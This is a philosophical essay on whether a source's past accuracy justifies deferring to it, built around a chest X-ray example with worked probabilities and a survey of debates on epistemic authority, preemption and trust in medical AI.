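# Can a Track Record Alone Justify Deference to an Authority?

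## What it means to defer to an authority

People get most of their beliefs from sources such as doctors, teachers, newspapers, reference books and, lately, computer programs. Philosophers call a source an "epistemic authority" when its better position on a subject gives others reason to believe what it says ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief). Such authorities are a topic in social epistemology, the study of how people depend on one another for what they know. People often choose authorities by their past success, and philosophers disagree about whether past success is enough to justify deferring to them.

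Suppose a source has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions of one kind, such as whether a spot on a chest X-ray is a tumour, and biopsies later showed that 900 of its answers were right. A junior doctor, the user, answered the same questions on her own and got 750 right. On a new X-ray, the source's answer is yes, but the user has looked at the image herself and thinks the answer is no. What should she believe? The source might be a senior radiologist, a printed checklist or a piece of software. The case doesn't specify which, because philosophers disagree about whether it matters.

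From the two scores, 90% for the source and 75% for herself, the user can infer something about who is right when they disagree, though less than she might expect. When two parties give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the source's mistakes are unrelated to the user's, then over 1,000 questions the source was right and the user wrong about 225 times (90% of the user's 250 mistakes), and the reverse happened about 75 times. So they disagreed about 300 times, and the source was right in 75% of those cases, not 90%. (That this equals the user's own score is a coincidence.) They agreed about 700 times, and both were right in about 675 of those cases, or just over 96%.

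In practice, mistakes tend to occur on the same questions, since a blurred image misleads everyone. If the source went wrong only where the user also did, it was right in every disagreement. If the two never went wrong on the same question, it was right in 250 of 350 disagreements, about 71%. All of these figures favour the source, but the user can still adopt its answer, keep her own, or suspend judgment. The figures also describe past disagreements as a whole, while she may know something about this particular X-ray.

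### Deference, reliance and trust

To defer is to adopt a source's answer in place of one's own because the source gave it. If a radiologist points out a spot's ragged edge to a junior doctor, who then sees for herself that the spot looks malignant, the junior doctor has changed her mind without deferring. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski wrote a 2012 book on epistemic authority that set much of the agenda for the current debate. As Baril explains in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book, Zagzebski requires "content-independence", meaning that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. By this test, the junior doctor defers if a "no" from the radiologist would have persuaded her just as a "yes" did.

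This definition leaves open what happens to her own reasons. They may drop out altogether, as defenders of "preemption" hold, or they may still count but be outweighed. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) uses "deference" for both cases, as does this discussion.

Reliance is broader than deference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, many philosophers accept Richard Holton's view that relying on something means planning on it happening, which a person can do despite having doubts. A clinic that books its biopsy slots expecting the source to deliver its answers by noon relies on the source, even if nobody there adopts any of the answers. On many accounts, trust is reliance plus the expectation that the other party will respond to one's dependence, and it leaves a person open to betrayal rather than just the disappointment of relying on an alarm clock that breaks.

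### Track record and reliability

A track record is the observed share of a source's past answers that were right. Reliability is the source's tendency to be right over a range of cases, including ones nobody has seen yet. The record is a sample of the reliability, and the user needs to know the reliability because the new X-ray is not among the 1,000.

A source's track record can misrepresent its reliability because the sample is small, since a 90% score may mean only nine right answers out of ten. It can also mislead because the new case differs from the old ones. A source that scored 90% on adults, for example, may do much worse on children. The reference class is the group of past cases from which someone estimates a source's accuracy in the present case. Lange therefore wants users of AI systems to keep reassessing reliability rather than infer it from earlier success.

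A track record also requires some way of finding out which answers were right. Biopsies do this for tumours, but it is much harder in ethics. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, cites Sarah McGrath's point that we have no independent check, free of serious controversy, on who gets moral questions right. Tests of language models on moral questions face a related difficulty. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. A high score on such a test shows agreement with humans, and it counts as a track record in the sense used here only if the humans were right.

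### Reasons to believe and rights to command

An epistemic authority gives people reason to believe something, while a practical authority has a right to direct what they do. Keren illustrates the difference with a traffic rule in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. An official directive to drive on the left can create a duty to do so where nobody had one before. An epistemic authority has no such power. A source's saying that a spot is a tumour does not make it one, nor does it create evidence where there was none. On Keren's account, an epistemic authority can only pass on good reasons that it already has. If it has none, the reason it gives its hearers is misleading.

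One person can have both practical and epistemic authority. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, gives the example of a fire chief, who has the right to give orders because of her superior knowledge of fires and rescues. But one kind can also occur without the other. If the hospital requires a biopsy whenever the source answers yes, the junior doctor must order one, but she can do so while believing that the spot is harmless. Jäger reports Benjamin McMyler's remark that one can obey a practical authority without trusting it to command the right action, but cannot believe an epistemic authority without trusting it for the truth.

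Even without the hospital's rule, she might order the biopsy only because a missed tumour does far more harm than a needless test. That would be sensible, but it would not show that she believed the source, and the question in the opening case is about belief.

### Authority is relative, expertise is not

Jäger compares several definitions of epistemic authority. They share the idea that a source is an authority for a person because it is in a substantially better position than that person to attain some epistemic good, such as true belief or understanding. They also agree that this authority is relative to a particular domain, time and epistemic good.

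Each of these qualifications makes a difference to the opening case:

- The source outdoes a user who is right 75% of the time. It is no authority for a specialist who is right 95% of the time.
- Its record on tumours gives it no standing on bone fractures.
- It can lose its standing. Jäger borrows an example from Zagzebski in which a doctor whose advice used to be sound one day tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day; the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority.
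- A source that only ever prints "yes" or "no" may be an authority for true belief and offer nothing at all by way of understanding.

The word "substantially" also matters. Jäger says that if one party is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, we would not normally count the first as an authority for the second. He gives no cut-off, and thinks the appropriate gap varies with the domain, the goals and the stakes. At 80% and 78%, the weaker party makes 22 mistakes for every 20 by the stronger. If a source is right 90% of the time and its user 75%, the user makes 25 mistakes for every 10 by the source, which looks like a substantial gap by any ordinary standard. A gap can also be too wide, because a layperson may be unable to follow a far more advanced source.

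Jäger's definitions differ over what the user has to believe. On a purely subjective definition, a source is her authority if she believes it is in a much better position than she is, so a fraud who convinced her with a forged record would qualify. On a purely objective definition, the source is her authority if it is in fact in a much better position, even if she has never heard of its record. Jäger prefers to require both the fact and the belief. His fullest version adds that she must correctly believe the source is able and prepared to help her reach her epistemic goals. Authority therefore need not pass along a chain. A physicist may be a radiologist's authority on imaging, and the radiologist a junior doctor's, without the physicist being the junior doctor's authority, because the junior doctor may have no beliefs about the physicist.

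Unlike authority, expertise does not depend on who is asking. On Alvin Goldman's definition, which Jäger discusses, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a domain than most people do, and the total number of true beliefs must be very substantial. In an example Jäger takes from Michel Croce, a grandmother can be her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe without being an expert on fish. Conversely, on Jäger's fullest definition, an expert who cannot or will not help a layperson is not that layperson's authority. The opening case compares the source only with one user, which is the comparison that authority depends on but does not establish whether the source is an expert.

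Accounts differ on whether something other than a person can be an authority. According to Baril, Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems. Jäger accepts that people speak of theories and instruments as having authority, but he considers the authority of persons more basic because people produce the theories and instruments. Lange argues that some AI systems qualify if authority depends on superior position and reliability and does not require beliefs or an intention to communicate. Some accounts do require beliefs, but Lange objects that AI systems intuitively seem to serve as authorities already. This objection is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks that people merely rely on such systems, as they rely on alarm clocks.

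### Three questions that people run together

"She should believe it", "it is an authority" and "it deserves her trust" are separate claims, though easily confused. Evidence for one may be no evidence for the others.

Whether it is rational to believe a source depends on more than whether the source is better than the user, as Keren shows with a pair of students. Al knows that he and Sue, a sophomore, are both very likely to get a certain question wrong, though Sue is slightly less so. Adopting Sue's answer is the best method Al has, but it does not justify his belief. If asked how he knows, he cannot reply that his other methods are even worse. A person is normally justified in taking the best available action, but the best available belief can still be unjustified. So the source's 90% accuracy in the opening case matters apart from its 15-point lead over the user. A source at 55% with a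 user at 40% would have the same lead, but there would be much less reason to believe it.

It can be rational to believe a source that is not an authority. A radiologist, for example, may take a patient's word for when a cough began without regarding the patient as an authority on anything. Keren explains the difference in terms of duty, arguing that a trustworthy speaker can make it responsible for me to believe without weighing the evidence myself, whereas an authority makes it irresponsible for me to rely on my own assessment instead. Not everyone accepts that such duties exist, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) is about whether experts' opinions bind us at all.

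The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on trust distinguishes justified trust, which may rest on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose target really is trustworthy. A person can therefore be justified in trusting someone who turns out to be untrustworthy. Suppose an adviser has been right 90% of the time only because an inspector checks his work and he fears for his job. While the inspector is there, the user has good reason to believe what the adviser tells her. But on many accounts he does not deserve her trust, because he is careful on account of the inspector and not because she depends on him. Trust in this richer sense may not apply to a source such as a checklist.

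### Four positions

Philosophers and other writers give at least four answers to what a source needs before its user should defer to it. Some of these answers are compatible, and a writer can hold parts of more than one.

- A record is enough. If the source has been right more often than the user on questions of this kind, she should adopt its answer when they disagree, a conclusion that Joseph Raz and Zagzebski support with what Lackey calls the Track Record Argument.
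- A record earns weight only. The source's answer is a strong piece of evidence, to combine with whatever else the user knows about the X-ray, which is how Lackey would have us treat experts and how Lange would have us treat AI systems.
- Judgment is also needed. The source must be able to notice what matters in the particular case, including features that no earlier case provided for, and its verdicts must fit together and improve over time. Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, draws a related line, for moral reasoning in language models, between reasoning well about one case and reasoning over many cases in a way that makes sense as a whole.
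- Answerability is also needed. The source must be open to demands for reasons and to correction, and must bear responsibility for what it has said; Lackey asks for part of this when she requires experts to be in a position to respond to challenges.

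## The case that a track record is enough

The argument for deferring to a source because of its record began in political philosophy, as an argument about obeying orders. Raz's *The Problem of Authority* addresses how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, which he called the "service conception", is that authorities serve the people they direct by helping them do what they already have good reason to do. Two of Raz's claims about authority were later applied to belief.

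The "normal justification thesis" is a test of who has authority. As Himma summarises it in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what right reason requires by following its directives than by following their own judgment. A skipper who orders the crew to shorten sail passes this test if the crew would handle the boat better if they obeyed than if each of them judged the wind alone.

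Under the "preemption thesis", an authority's decision replaces people's own reasons. Raz's model is an arbitrator. Two people who take a dispute to arbitration expect a decision that sums up the reasons on both sides. If one of them then weighs the decision against those reasons, they count twice and the arbitration was pointless. So the decision, in the words of Raz that Himma quotes, "is also meant to replace the reasons on which it depends".

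Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that being a better guide is the wrong kind of reason for a right to command. That objection matters less for belief, where nobody gives orders.

### From orders to beliefs

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, restates the account of authority in her 2012 book and replies to objections. Her preemption thesis is that an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" and does not merely join them (p stands for any claim). In place of Raz's single test she has two, and passing either is enough:

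- I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to get a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work it out myself.
- I conscientiously judge that a belief I take from the authority is more likely to survive my own future reflection than one I work out myself.

A track record bears most directly on the test about truth, which Zagzebski thinks even an "epistemic egoist" should accept. Such an egoist, as she defines the term, gives other people's beliefs no credit until those people have proved reliable. A record of 900 right answers out of 1,000 is about the best proof an egoist could ask for.

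Jäger points out that preemption requires me both to adopt the authority's belief and to replace my own reasons with the single reason that the authority holds it. A person could do the first without the second, for example by siding with the radiologist while still giving some weight to their own reading of the X-ray. The two requirements therefore need separate support, and the track-record argument supports adopting the belief much better than it supports replacing my reasons.

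### The track-record argument

Raz's argument for preemption, which Zagzebski took over, compares two policies. Under one, the user always adopts the source's answer. Under the other, she makes up her own mind, gives the source's answer some extra weight because it has the better record, and then goes with whichever answer comes out ahead. Raz's own example was about buying and selling shares. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

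- On some range of questions, the source is right more often than the user.
- If she adopts its answer every time, she will be right exactly as often as it is.
- If she only gives its answer extra weight, she will sometimes keep her own answer when the two disagree.
- On those occasions she will be right less often than the source.
- So she can match the source's accuracy only by adopting its answer every time.

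In the X-ray case, if the two parties' mistakes are unrelated, the source is right in 225 of the 300 disagreements. Suppose the junior doctor keeps her own answer in 100 of the 300, with no ability to tell which disagreements she has right. She will be right in about 25 of them, where the source would have been right in about 75. Her total falls to about 850, from the 900 she would get by always deferring. That is still far better than the 750 she scores alone, but she loses half a right answer, on average, each time she overrides the source. Giving the source more weight reduces the number of overrides, but the loss disappears only if she never overrides it.

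The most questionable step is the claim about the cases where she keeps her own answer. She is right in only 25% of all disagreements, but she could be right more often in those cases. If she feels certain in 60 of the 300 disagreements and is right in 40 of those 60, overriding the source only when she feels certain brings her total to 920, which is higher than the source's. Raz rules this out by assuming that she has no other relevant information.

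A defender can also reply that someone who can pick out the source's mistakes is better placed than the source to judge those questions, so the source was never her authority on them. This reply is fair, but it saves the argument by applying it to fewer questions, and she can't tell which ones from a single score over 1,000 mixed cases.

### Working out a single disagreement

In the opening case, the source's answer for one X-ray is that there is a tumour, and the user's is that there isn't. Suppose the probability of a tumour is 50% before anyone looks at the X-ray.

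If there is a tumour, the source answers yes with probability 0.9 and the user answers no with probability 0.25, so this pair of answers comes up with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. If there is no tumour, the source answers yes with probability 0.1 and the user answers no with probability 0.75, which gives 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that the source is right, given this pair of answers, is therefore

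0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.225 / 0.300 = 75%.

This matches the share of past disagreements in which the source was right, but it takes several assumptions to get there:

- Yes and no are equally likely to be correct before anyone looks.
- Each party is as accurate on X-rays with tumours as on X-rays without them.
- Their mistakes are independent, so that once we know whether there is a tumour, learning that one party erred tells us nothing about the other.
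- The new X-ray is like the earlier ones, and the scores reflect how reliable the two parties really are.
- The user knows nothing else that bears on this X-ray.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal starting chances. The source's yes multiplies the odds of a tumour by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and the user's no divides them by three (0.75 divided by 0.25), so together the two answers multiply the odds by three. Even odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. But if only one in ten of these X-rays shows a tumour, the odds start at 1 to 9 and end at 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The user should then believe her own answer, even though the source has a much better record.

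The source is right in 75% of disagreements overall, but that figure averages two kinds of disagreement. Over 1,000 such X-rays, there are about 90 on which the source's answer is yes and the user's is no, and the source is right on only about a quarter of them. There are about 210 on which the source's answer is no and the user's is yes, and the source is right on more than 96% of those.

None of this refutes the track-record argument. A careful defender would say that the user should keep a separate score for each kind of disagreement. When the source answers yes and she answers no, the source is not right more often than she is, so the argument gives her no reason to defer. But she could not have learned this from the two overall scores alone. She also needed to know how common tumours are or to have kept more detailed records.

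### Adopting the answer without dropping the reasons

If the starting chances are equal, the user should side with the source whenever the two disagree, so the argument succeeds on which answer to adopt. It is less clear that she should also discard her own reasons.

Defenders of preemption often make the case in terms of credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Popowicz gives a version of this argument in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* before developing his own account. If an authority has a credence of 0.78 in some claim and I mix in my own reasons against the claim, my credence will end up lower than the authority's. We are assuming that the authority is more likely to arrive at the right credence, so I would probably have done better to adopt the authority's.

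The X-ray figures show what is wrong with this inference. If a tumour is initially as likely as not, a yes from the source alone makes it 90% likely. If the user also says yes, the probability rises to just over 96%, and if she says no, it falls to 75%. Her reading is less accurate than the source's, but it adds information. If she ignores it and stays 90% confident whenever they disagree, she will be overconfident, because the source is right in only 75% of disagreements. This could affect the patient, since a doctor might well order a second scan at 75% but not at 90%.

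Zagzebski could answer that her thesis concerns outright belief, and Jäger notes that she does discuss it in those terms. A user who believes whatever the source answers will then hold the same beliefs whether or not she privately counts her own reading. This reply protects the advice to adopt the source's answer, but it gives the user no reason to drop her own reading, since dropping it gains her no true beliefs. Popowicz reports that Zagzebski sees a choice between having more true beliefs and having beliefs that reflect all of one's reasons, and that she prefers having more true beliefs. The user in this example doesn't face that choice, because she can count her own reading without losing any true beliefs.

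Outright belief raises a further complication, which Zagzebski credits to Arnon Keren. With shares, I can only sell or not sell, but with beliefs I can also suspend judgment. Keren argues that I may do better to suspend judgment in at least some cases where the expert and I disagree, because I then avoid the worst outcome, a false belief.

Whether he is right depends on how bad false beliefs are. If the junior doctor always defers, she ends up with 900 true beliefs and 100 false ones. If she suspends judgment in all 300 disagreements, she has 675 true beliefs and 25 false ones. Suspending judgment avoids 75 false beliefs but loses 225 true ones, so it is better only if a false belief is more than three times as bad as a true belief is good.

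Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgment too. If I believe when the authority believes and withhold when the authority withholds, my record will still be better than if I go my own way. Zagzebski concedes that someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about gaining true ones could reasonably withhold more often. Her main reply works well for a human radiologist who will admit that an image is inconclusive. It doesn't help with a source that outputs only yes or no, so the user of such a source has to rely on the three-to-one calculation.

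### Grundmann's undercutting argument

Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption with an argument about how an expert's verdict affects a layperson's evidence. He developed the argument, which doesn't involve counting right answers, with Jan Constantin.

The argument relies on a distinction between two ways of losing one's justification for a belief. A "rebutting" defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, strong enough to outweigh the reasons one had. An "undercutting" defeater is a reason to think that one's evidence doesn't support the belief. In Grundmann's example, Fred sees some widgets that look red and believes that they are red. A trustworthy colleague then tells him that they are under a red light. He can no longer use the way they look as evidence of their colour, even though she hasn't given him any reason to think that they are some other colour.

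Grundmann thinks a layperson should set aside her own evidence once she has an expert's verdict. He imagines a pupil, Sara, who learns from her teacher that Einstein discovered it isn't true that two events are either simultaneous or not. All her everyday experience counts against this, but she has good reason to think that Einstein took such experience into account and weighed it better than she could. If she adds her own experience to his verdict, her view will differ at least slightly from his, and any difference is probably a mistake. She may have counted the same evidence twice, used evidence that he knew to be irrelevant, or given it the wrong weight.

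Since undercutting is something nearly every philosopher already accepts, Grundmann regards this as the most promising argument for preemption. He limits it carefully. It applies only if the layperson has no reason to believe any of the following:

- that she has relevant evidence the expert hasn't considered;
- that the expert relied on reasons from outside their own field;
- that more than one answer would be rational on the same evidence.

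The argument also affects only her reasons within the expert's domain. She can still use logic, her knowledge of other subjects and her knowledge of what other experts think, and Grundmann relies on these to explain how she can reject some obviously false expert claims. If her evidence that someone is an expert is weak, it undercuts her reasons at most partially.

How often do people meet the condition about shared evidence? Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain leg at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed. Jäger observes that the instructor probably didn't know Bocheński's reasons, and that they may have been good.

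In the X-ray case the source has seen the same image as the junior doctor, but it may not have taken account of everything she saw. Their joint record offers a way to check. If her reading added nothing to the source's, the source would be right 90% of the time whether or not she agreed with it. Since she is right 75% of the time, they would then agree on about 812 of the 1,000 X-rays, and the source would be right in about 169 of the other 188. If instead they agree on only about 700 and the source is right in 75% of the disagreements, she is picking up something that the source misses and shouldn't treat her reading as undercut.

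The same check helps with a dispute over double counting. Jäger doubts that a layperson who keeps her own reason is counting it twice, because her reason is one fact and an expert's believing something partly on the basis of it is another. He is right about that, but if the source is right 90% of the time regardless of her answer, adding her answer still gains her nothing. Whether the source's accuracy depends on her answer is an empirical question that can't be answered from separate scores for her and the source.

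Jäger also objects to how Grundmann and Constantin treat cases where the layperson can check for herself. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and can't see it. They say she may trust her eyes because the question has now left the astronomer's domain. Jäger replies that the same would then be true if she did see the comet, so astronomers would lose their authority whenever someone confirmed their predictions.

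This seems less damaging than he suggests. Grundmann defines domains by method rather than subject matter, so the astronomer can still be the authority on where comets will be next year without being any better than other people at seeing whether one is overhead tonight.

Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends the track-record argument against some objections and concludes that a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz, in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, argue that preemption is false if one adds some reasonable assumptions about reliability to the framework.

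Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that a track record is enough. Sara defers because of what she believes about how Einstein reached his view, including that he considered evidence like hers, and she couldn't have learned that from his track record alone.

### Reliabilism and the clairvoyant

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed a form of reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Eyesight in good light is reliable, unlike wishful thinking, and a person can have justified beliefs through eyesight without knowing how eyes work. Believing whatever a certain source answers about chest X-rays is also a process. If the source is reliable, so is the process, and the user's beliefs are justified even if she has no idea how the source reaches its answers.

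The best-known objection is in BonJour's *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980). BonJour imagines Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant on certain subjects but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the President is in New York City. Simple reliabilism implies that this belief is justified. BonJour thinks this is plainly wrong, because from Norman's perspective the belief is no better than a hunch.

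A junior doctor would be in Norman's position if she found an unlabelled machine in a hospital cupboard and believed the first answer it printed. Even if the machine happened to be 90% reliable, she would not be justified in believing it. The junior doctor in the running case is better placed because she has seen the source's answers on 1,000 X-rays and knows what the biopsies showed. Norman's belief about the President would likewise seem much better justified if he had recorded his hunches, checked them against the newspapers and found that 900 out of 1,000 were right.

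I think this is a good reply to BonJour in defense of track records, but it requires giving up simple reliabilism. The diarist differs from Norman in having evidence, and reliabilism was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

The two views would also disagree if the diary were a forgery and the hunches were no better than chance. A reliabilist would say that Norman's belief was unjustified, however impressive the diary looked. A cautious defender of track records can require both that the source be reliable and that the user have a record showing it.

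Goldman himself added that a belief isn't justified if the person had another reliable process available which, had she used it as well, would have led her not to hold the belief. In the X-ray case, the junior doctor's own reading, which is 75% accurate, could be such a process. With even starting chances, she would still believe the source after taking her reading into account. If only one X-ray in ten shows a tumour, her reading would change her mind, and Goldman's condition then counts against simply taking the source's word.

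### Extending the argument to machines

The track-record argument doesn't require the source to be a person. Zagzebski counts GPS systems as authorities because someone who knows better than I do how to reach my goals knew it before telling me anything, so an authority can meet her test without telling me anything. She adds that the authority of persons is stronger because it involves trust between the two parties, and she agrees with McMyler that the power to give preemptive reasons isn't sufficient for authority "in its most interesting sense".

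Like Lange, Hauswald (2025) argues in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* that AI systems can be epistemic authorities even if they have no beliefs or intentions. If he is right, the remaining question is what a user needs to know about such a system before deferring to it.

The most developed reliabilist answer started with computer simulations. A simulation may involve so many steps that no human being could check them all, a condition philosophers call "epistemic opacity". Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that scientists can be justified in believing the results anyway, provided that the simulation is a reliable process. They call this view "computational reliabilism" and list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

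- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit the world;
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result holds up across different models;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- the knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation.

Only the history of implementations resembles a track record in the ordinary sense, though validation also involves comparing results with known answers. So computational reliabilism supports the claim that users needn't understand how a machine reaches its answers, but not the claim that a score is all they need.

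Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, apply the view to medical AI. They argue that doctors can be justified in believing the output of an opaque system if it is reliable, and that more transparency isn't always necessary. But they don't conclude that doctors may therefore act on the output. Whether to operate, for instance, depends on both whether the diagnosis is right and what is good for the patient, so doctors still have to deliberate.

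*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general. It broadens the list of indicators to include formal methods, performance metrics, the competence of experts and the research culture in which people develop and maintain the algorithm. This makes the theory more plausible but moves it further from the idea that a record is enough. Suppose the source in the X-ray case is a program with a score of 900 out of 1,000 and no other known history. Durán's indicators would give the user reason to ask who built it, how they tested it and whether anyone has changed it since.

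Grundmann's argument is harder to extend to such a program. A senior radiologist who disagrees with the junior doctor has probably considered the kind of thing she noticed. A program that receives only the image can't use the patient's smoking history or last year's scan. If the junior doctor knows about these, she has evidence that the program lacks, so her own reasons still count, however good the program's score.

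Lange calls the extension of preemption to authoritative AI systems "AI preemptionism" and rejects it, partly because such systems are opaque and often give no sign when they are wrong. The program in the X-ray case prints yes or no in the same way every time, even for cases beyond its competence, where a human expert in the same position may hesitate or ask for a second opinion.

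## The view that a good record earns weight but not surrender

The main rival to preemption is the total evidence view, on which a source's answer is one reason among the user's other reasons. It is often a very heavy one, and the source's record determines how heavy. The two views lead to different conclusions only when the user has evidence of her own. If the junior doctor can only guess, and is right half the time, a yes from the source should leave her 90% confident whether she counts her guess or ignores it.

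Jäger divides the critics of preemption by how far they go. Moderate critics, including himself and Katherine Dormandy, think preempting can be appropriate, for example when the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Uncompromising critics such as Lackey think it never is. When the layperson is clueless, the dispute has no practical effect, because the layperson's own opinion would be a guess and would carry no weight either way.

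### The expert as adviser

Lackey thinks people should treat all experts the way jurors treat expert witnesses. Jurors weigh an expert's testimony along with the rest of the evidence, and often both sides call experts. Nobody tells jurors that the testimony replaces the other evidence, and if it did, there would be little point in having a jury.

Lackey's main target is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski supports with experiments on guessing which light will flash. Suppose a green light flashes 75% of the time and a red one the rest. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to match the frequencies, choosing green 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Zagzebski concludes that we should always follow an expert's advice. Lackey answers that people would do just as well as the rats if they kept all their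 reasons but always let the expert's answer outweigh them. The experiments concern which answer to choose, so they don't support discarding the other reasons.

Lackey also suggests two policies that she thinks would beat the rats. One is to follow the expert except when one knows that the expert is wrong. This policy can't lose, because nobody can know something false, but it isn't much use as a guide, because someone who is mistakenly certain that the expert is wrong will usually think she knows it. The other is to make an exception whenever one is certain that the expert is wrong. This is easier to follow but can lose, because it works only if the user, when she feels certain, is right more often than the expert.

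Treating experts as advisers also changes what people should look for in them. Lackey thinks experts must still be reliable, but they must also have qualities such as explaining clearly and listening well. Her example is a hospital ethics consultant, who may say many true things and still fail a family by bullying them. She argues that these qualities help people choose between experts who disagree, since a layperson who can't tell which expert is right may be able to tell which explains better.

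A quack can explain things clearly and listen patiently, so these qualities are evidence that an adviser is right only if advisers who have them tend to be right more often. Lackey gives good reasons for wanting an adviser who has them, but the junior doctor still needs another way to find out whether a spot is a tumour.

### Keeping one's own reasons

Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) contrasts a "Hobbesian" approach to authority, in which people hand over their judgment, with a "Socratic" one. A Socratic authority helps people weigh their own reasons, and may not know the answer itself, as Socrates often claimed he didn't. Teachers usually work this way too, since they want pupils to see where their reasoning went wrong and not just copy the answer. A radiologist might tell a junior doctor that she was right about a spot's smooth edge but gave it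 too much weight. That should help her with the next X-ray, but only if she hasn't discarded the reasoning being corrected.

Grundmann replies that understanding can come later. The layperson first adopts the expert's view and then practises reasoning about the subject "off-line", without basing any beliefs on the results. Once her practice answers regularly match the expert's, she has become an expert herself and can rely on her own reasons. Grundmann seems right on this point. The value of understanding is a reason to keep working out one's own answers, but it doesn't follow that those answers should affect what one believes in the meantime.

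Dormandy's argument does concern what to believe today. As Jäger reports it, she considers someone who has a good reason r for believing p and then learns a, that an authority believes p too. She argues that r and a together support p better than a does alone:

Pr(p | a and r) > Pr(p | a).

The X-ray figures fit this, since a tumour is 90% likely if the source says yes and just over 96% likely if both parties do. In Jäger's summary, the two reasons must be consistent and logically independent, and neither may make the other less likely. Those conditions aren't quite sufficient, because r must also carry some information that the source's answer leaves out. If r is a spot's ragged edge and the source has already given the edge its full weight, r adds nothing to that answer.

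If the user's reasons count when they agree with the source, they also have to count when they disagree. When the source answers yes, the user also answers yes 70% of the time, and a tumour is then 96.4% likely. The other 30% of the time she answers no, and a tumour is 75% likely. The average, 0.7 × 96.4% + 0.3 × 75%, is the 90% that the source's yes supports by itself. Her agreement can therefore raise the probability above 90% only if her disagreement lowers it.

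Keeping one's own reasons also helps if the source proves unreliable. Suppose both parties answer yes and the source then turns out to be a fraud who answered at random. A user who kept her own reading is still 75% confident that there is a tumour, but one who had no reading is back at 50%. A defender of preemption could say that the user never lost her reading and can now use it again. Lackey is more worried about evidence that the user never gathered. Someone who believes whatever the source says has little cause to look hard at the images or ask for other opinions, so she may have no other evidence if the source is discredited.

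### When weighing beats replacing

The user gains most from weighing when she is unusually good at some kind of case. Suppose the junior doctor spent two years on a ward for a lung disease whose scars look like tumours. On X-rays of patients with this disease she is right 95% of the time, while the source is right 90% of the time, as it is elsewhere. If their errors are independent, the probability that the source is right when they disagree about one of these patients is

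0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 = 32%.

So she should believe her own answer.

A defender of preemption could reply, as before, that the source isn't her authority on these patients, but that wouldn't settle what she should do with its answer. On the weighing view, she should keep her own answer, but the disagreement should lower her confidence in it from 95% to 68%, which might be low enough to justify another scan.

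The gain in right answers is small. If 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease, she gets 95 of them right and the source gets 90. If she uses her own answers for those patients and the source's for everyone else, she gets 905 right instead of 900.

The advice to believe her own answer holds even if the two parties' errors aren't independent, though the 32% figure would change. Suppose they never go wrong on the same X-ray. Over 1,000 patients with the disease, they would disagree 150 times, and the source would be right in 50 of those cases, or 33%. If the source made every error she made, they would disagree 50 times and the source would be wrong every time.

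Whether the source's error rate depends on the kind of case matters much more. She may be right on 95% of these X-rays because they are easy, and then the source probably does better on them too. If it is right on 98% of them, the probability that it is right when they disagree rises to 72%, and she should side with it after all. So she needs to know how often it is right about patients with this disease.

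She also has to recognise the cases she is good at. She is right on 750 of the 1,000 X-rays overall, so she must be right on only about 73% of those outside the special group. If she picks out 200 X-rays and only half belong to the group, she will get about 168 right, while the source would have got 180. To match the source, she needs about 78% of the X-rays she picks out to belong to the group. Recognising these X-rays is easy if the disease is written in the patient's notes, but much harder if she has only a feeling that this is her sort of case. Studies of human overrides test whether people can recognise such cases in practice.

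### The doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills

In Zagzebski's original version of the pills example, a doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. Zagzebski says the patient can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he trusts his belief that he shouldn't take so many pills more than he trusts his judgment of the doctor. Lackey objects that the patient is rejecting the advice by weighing it against what he already knows, even though preemption was supposed to exclude that knowledge from consideration. She doubts that he could even find the advice outrageous if his other reasons didn't count.

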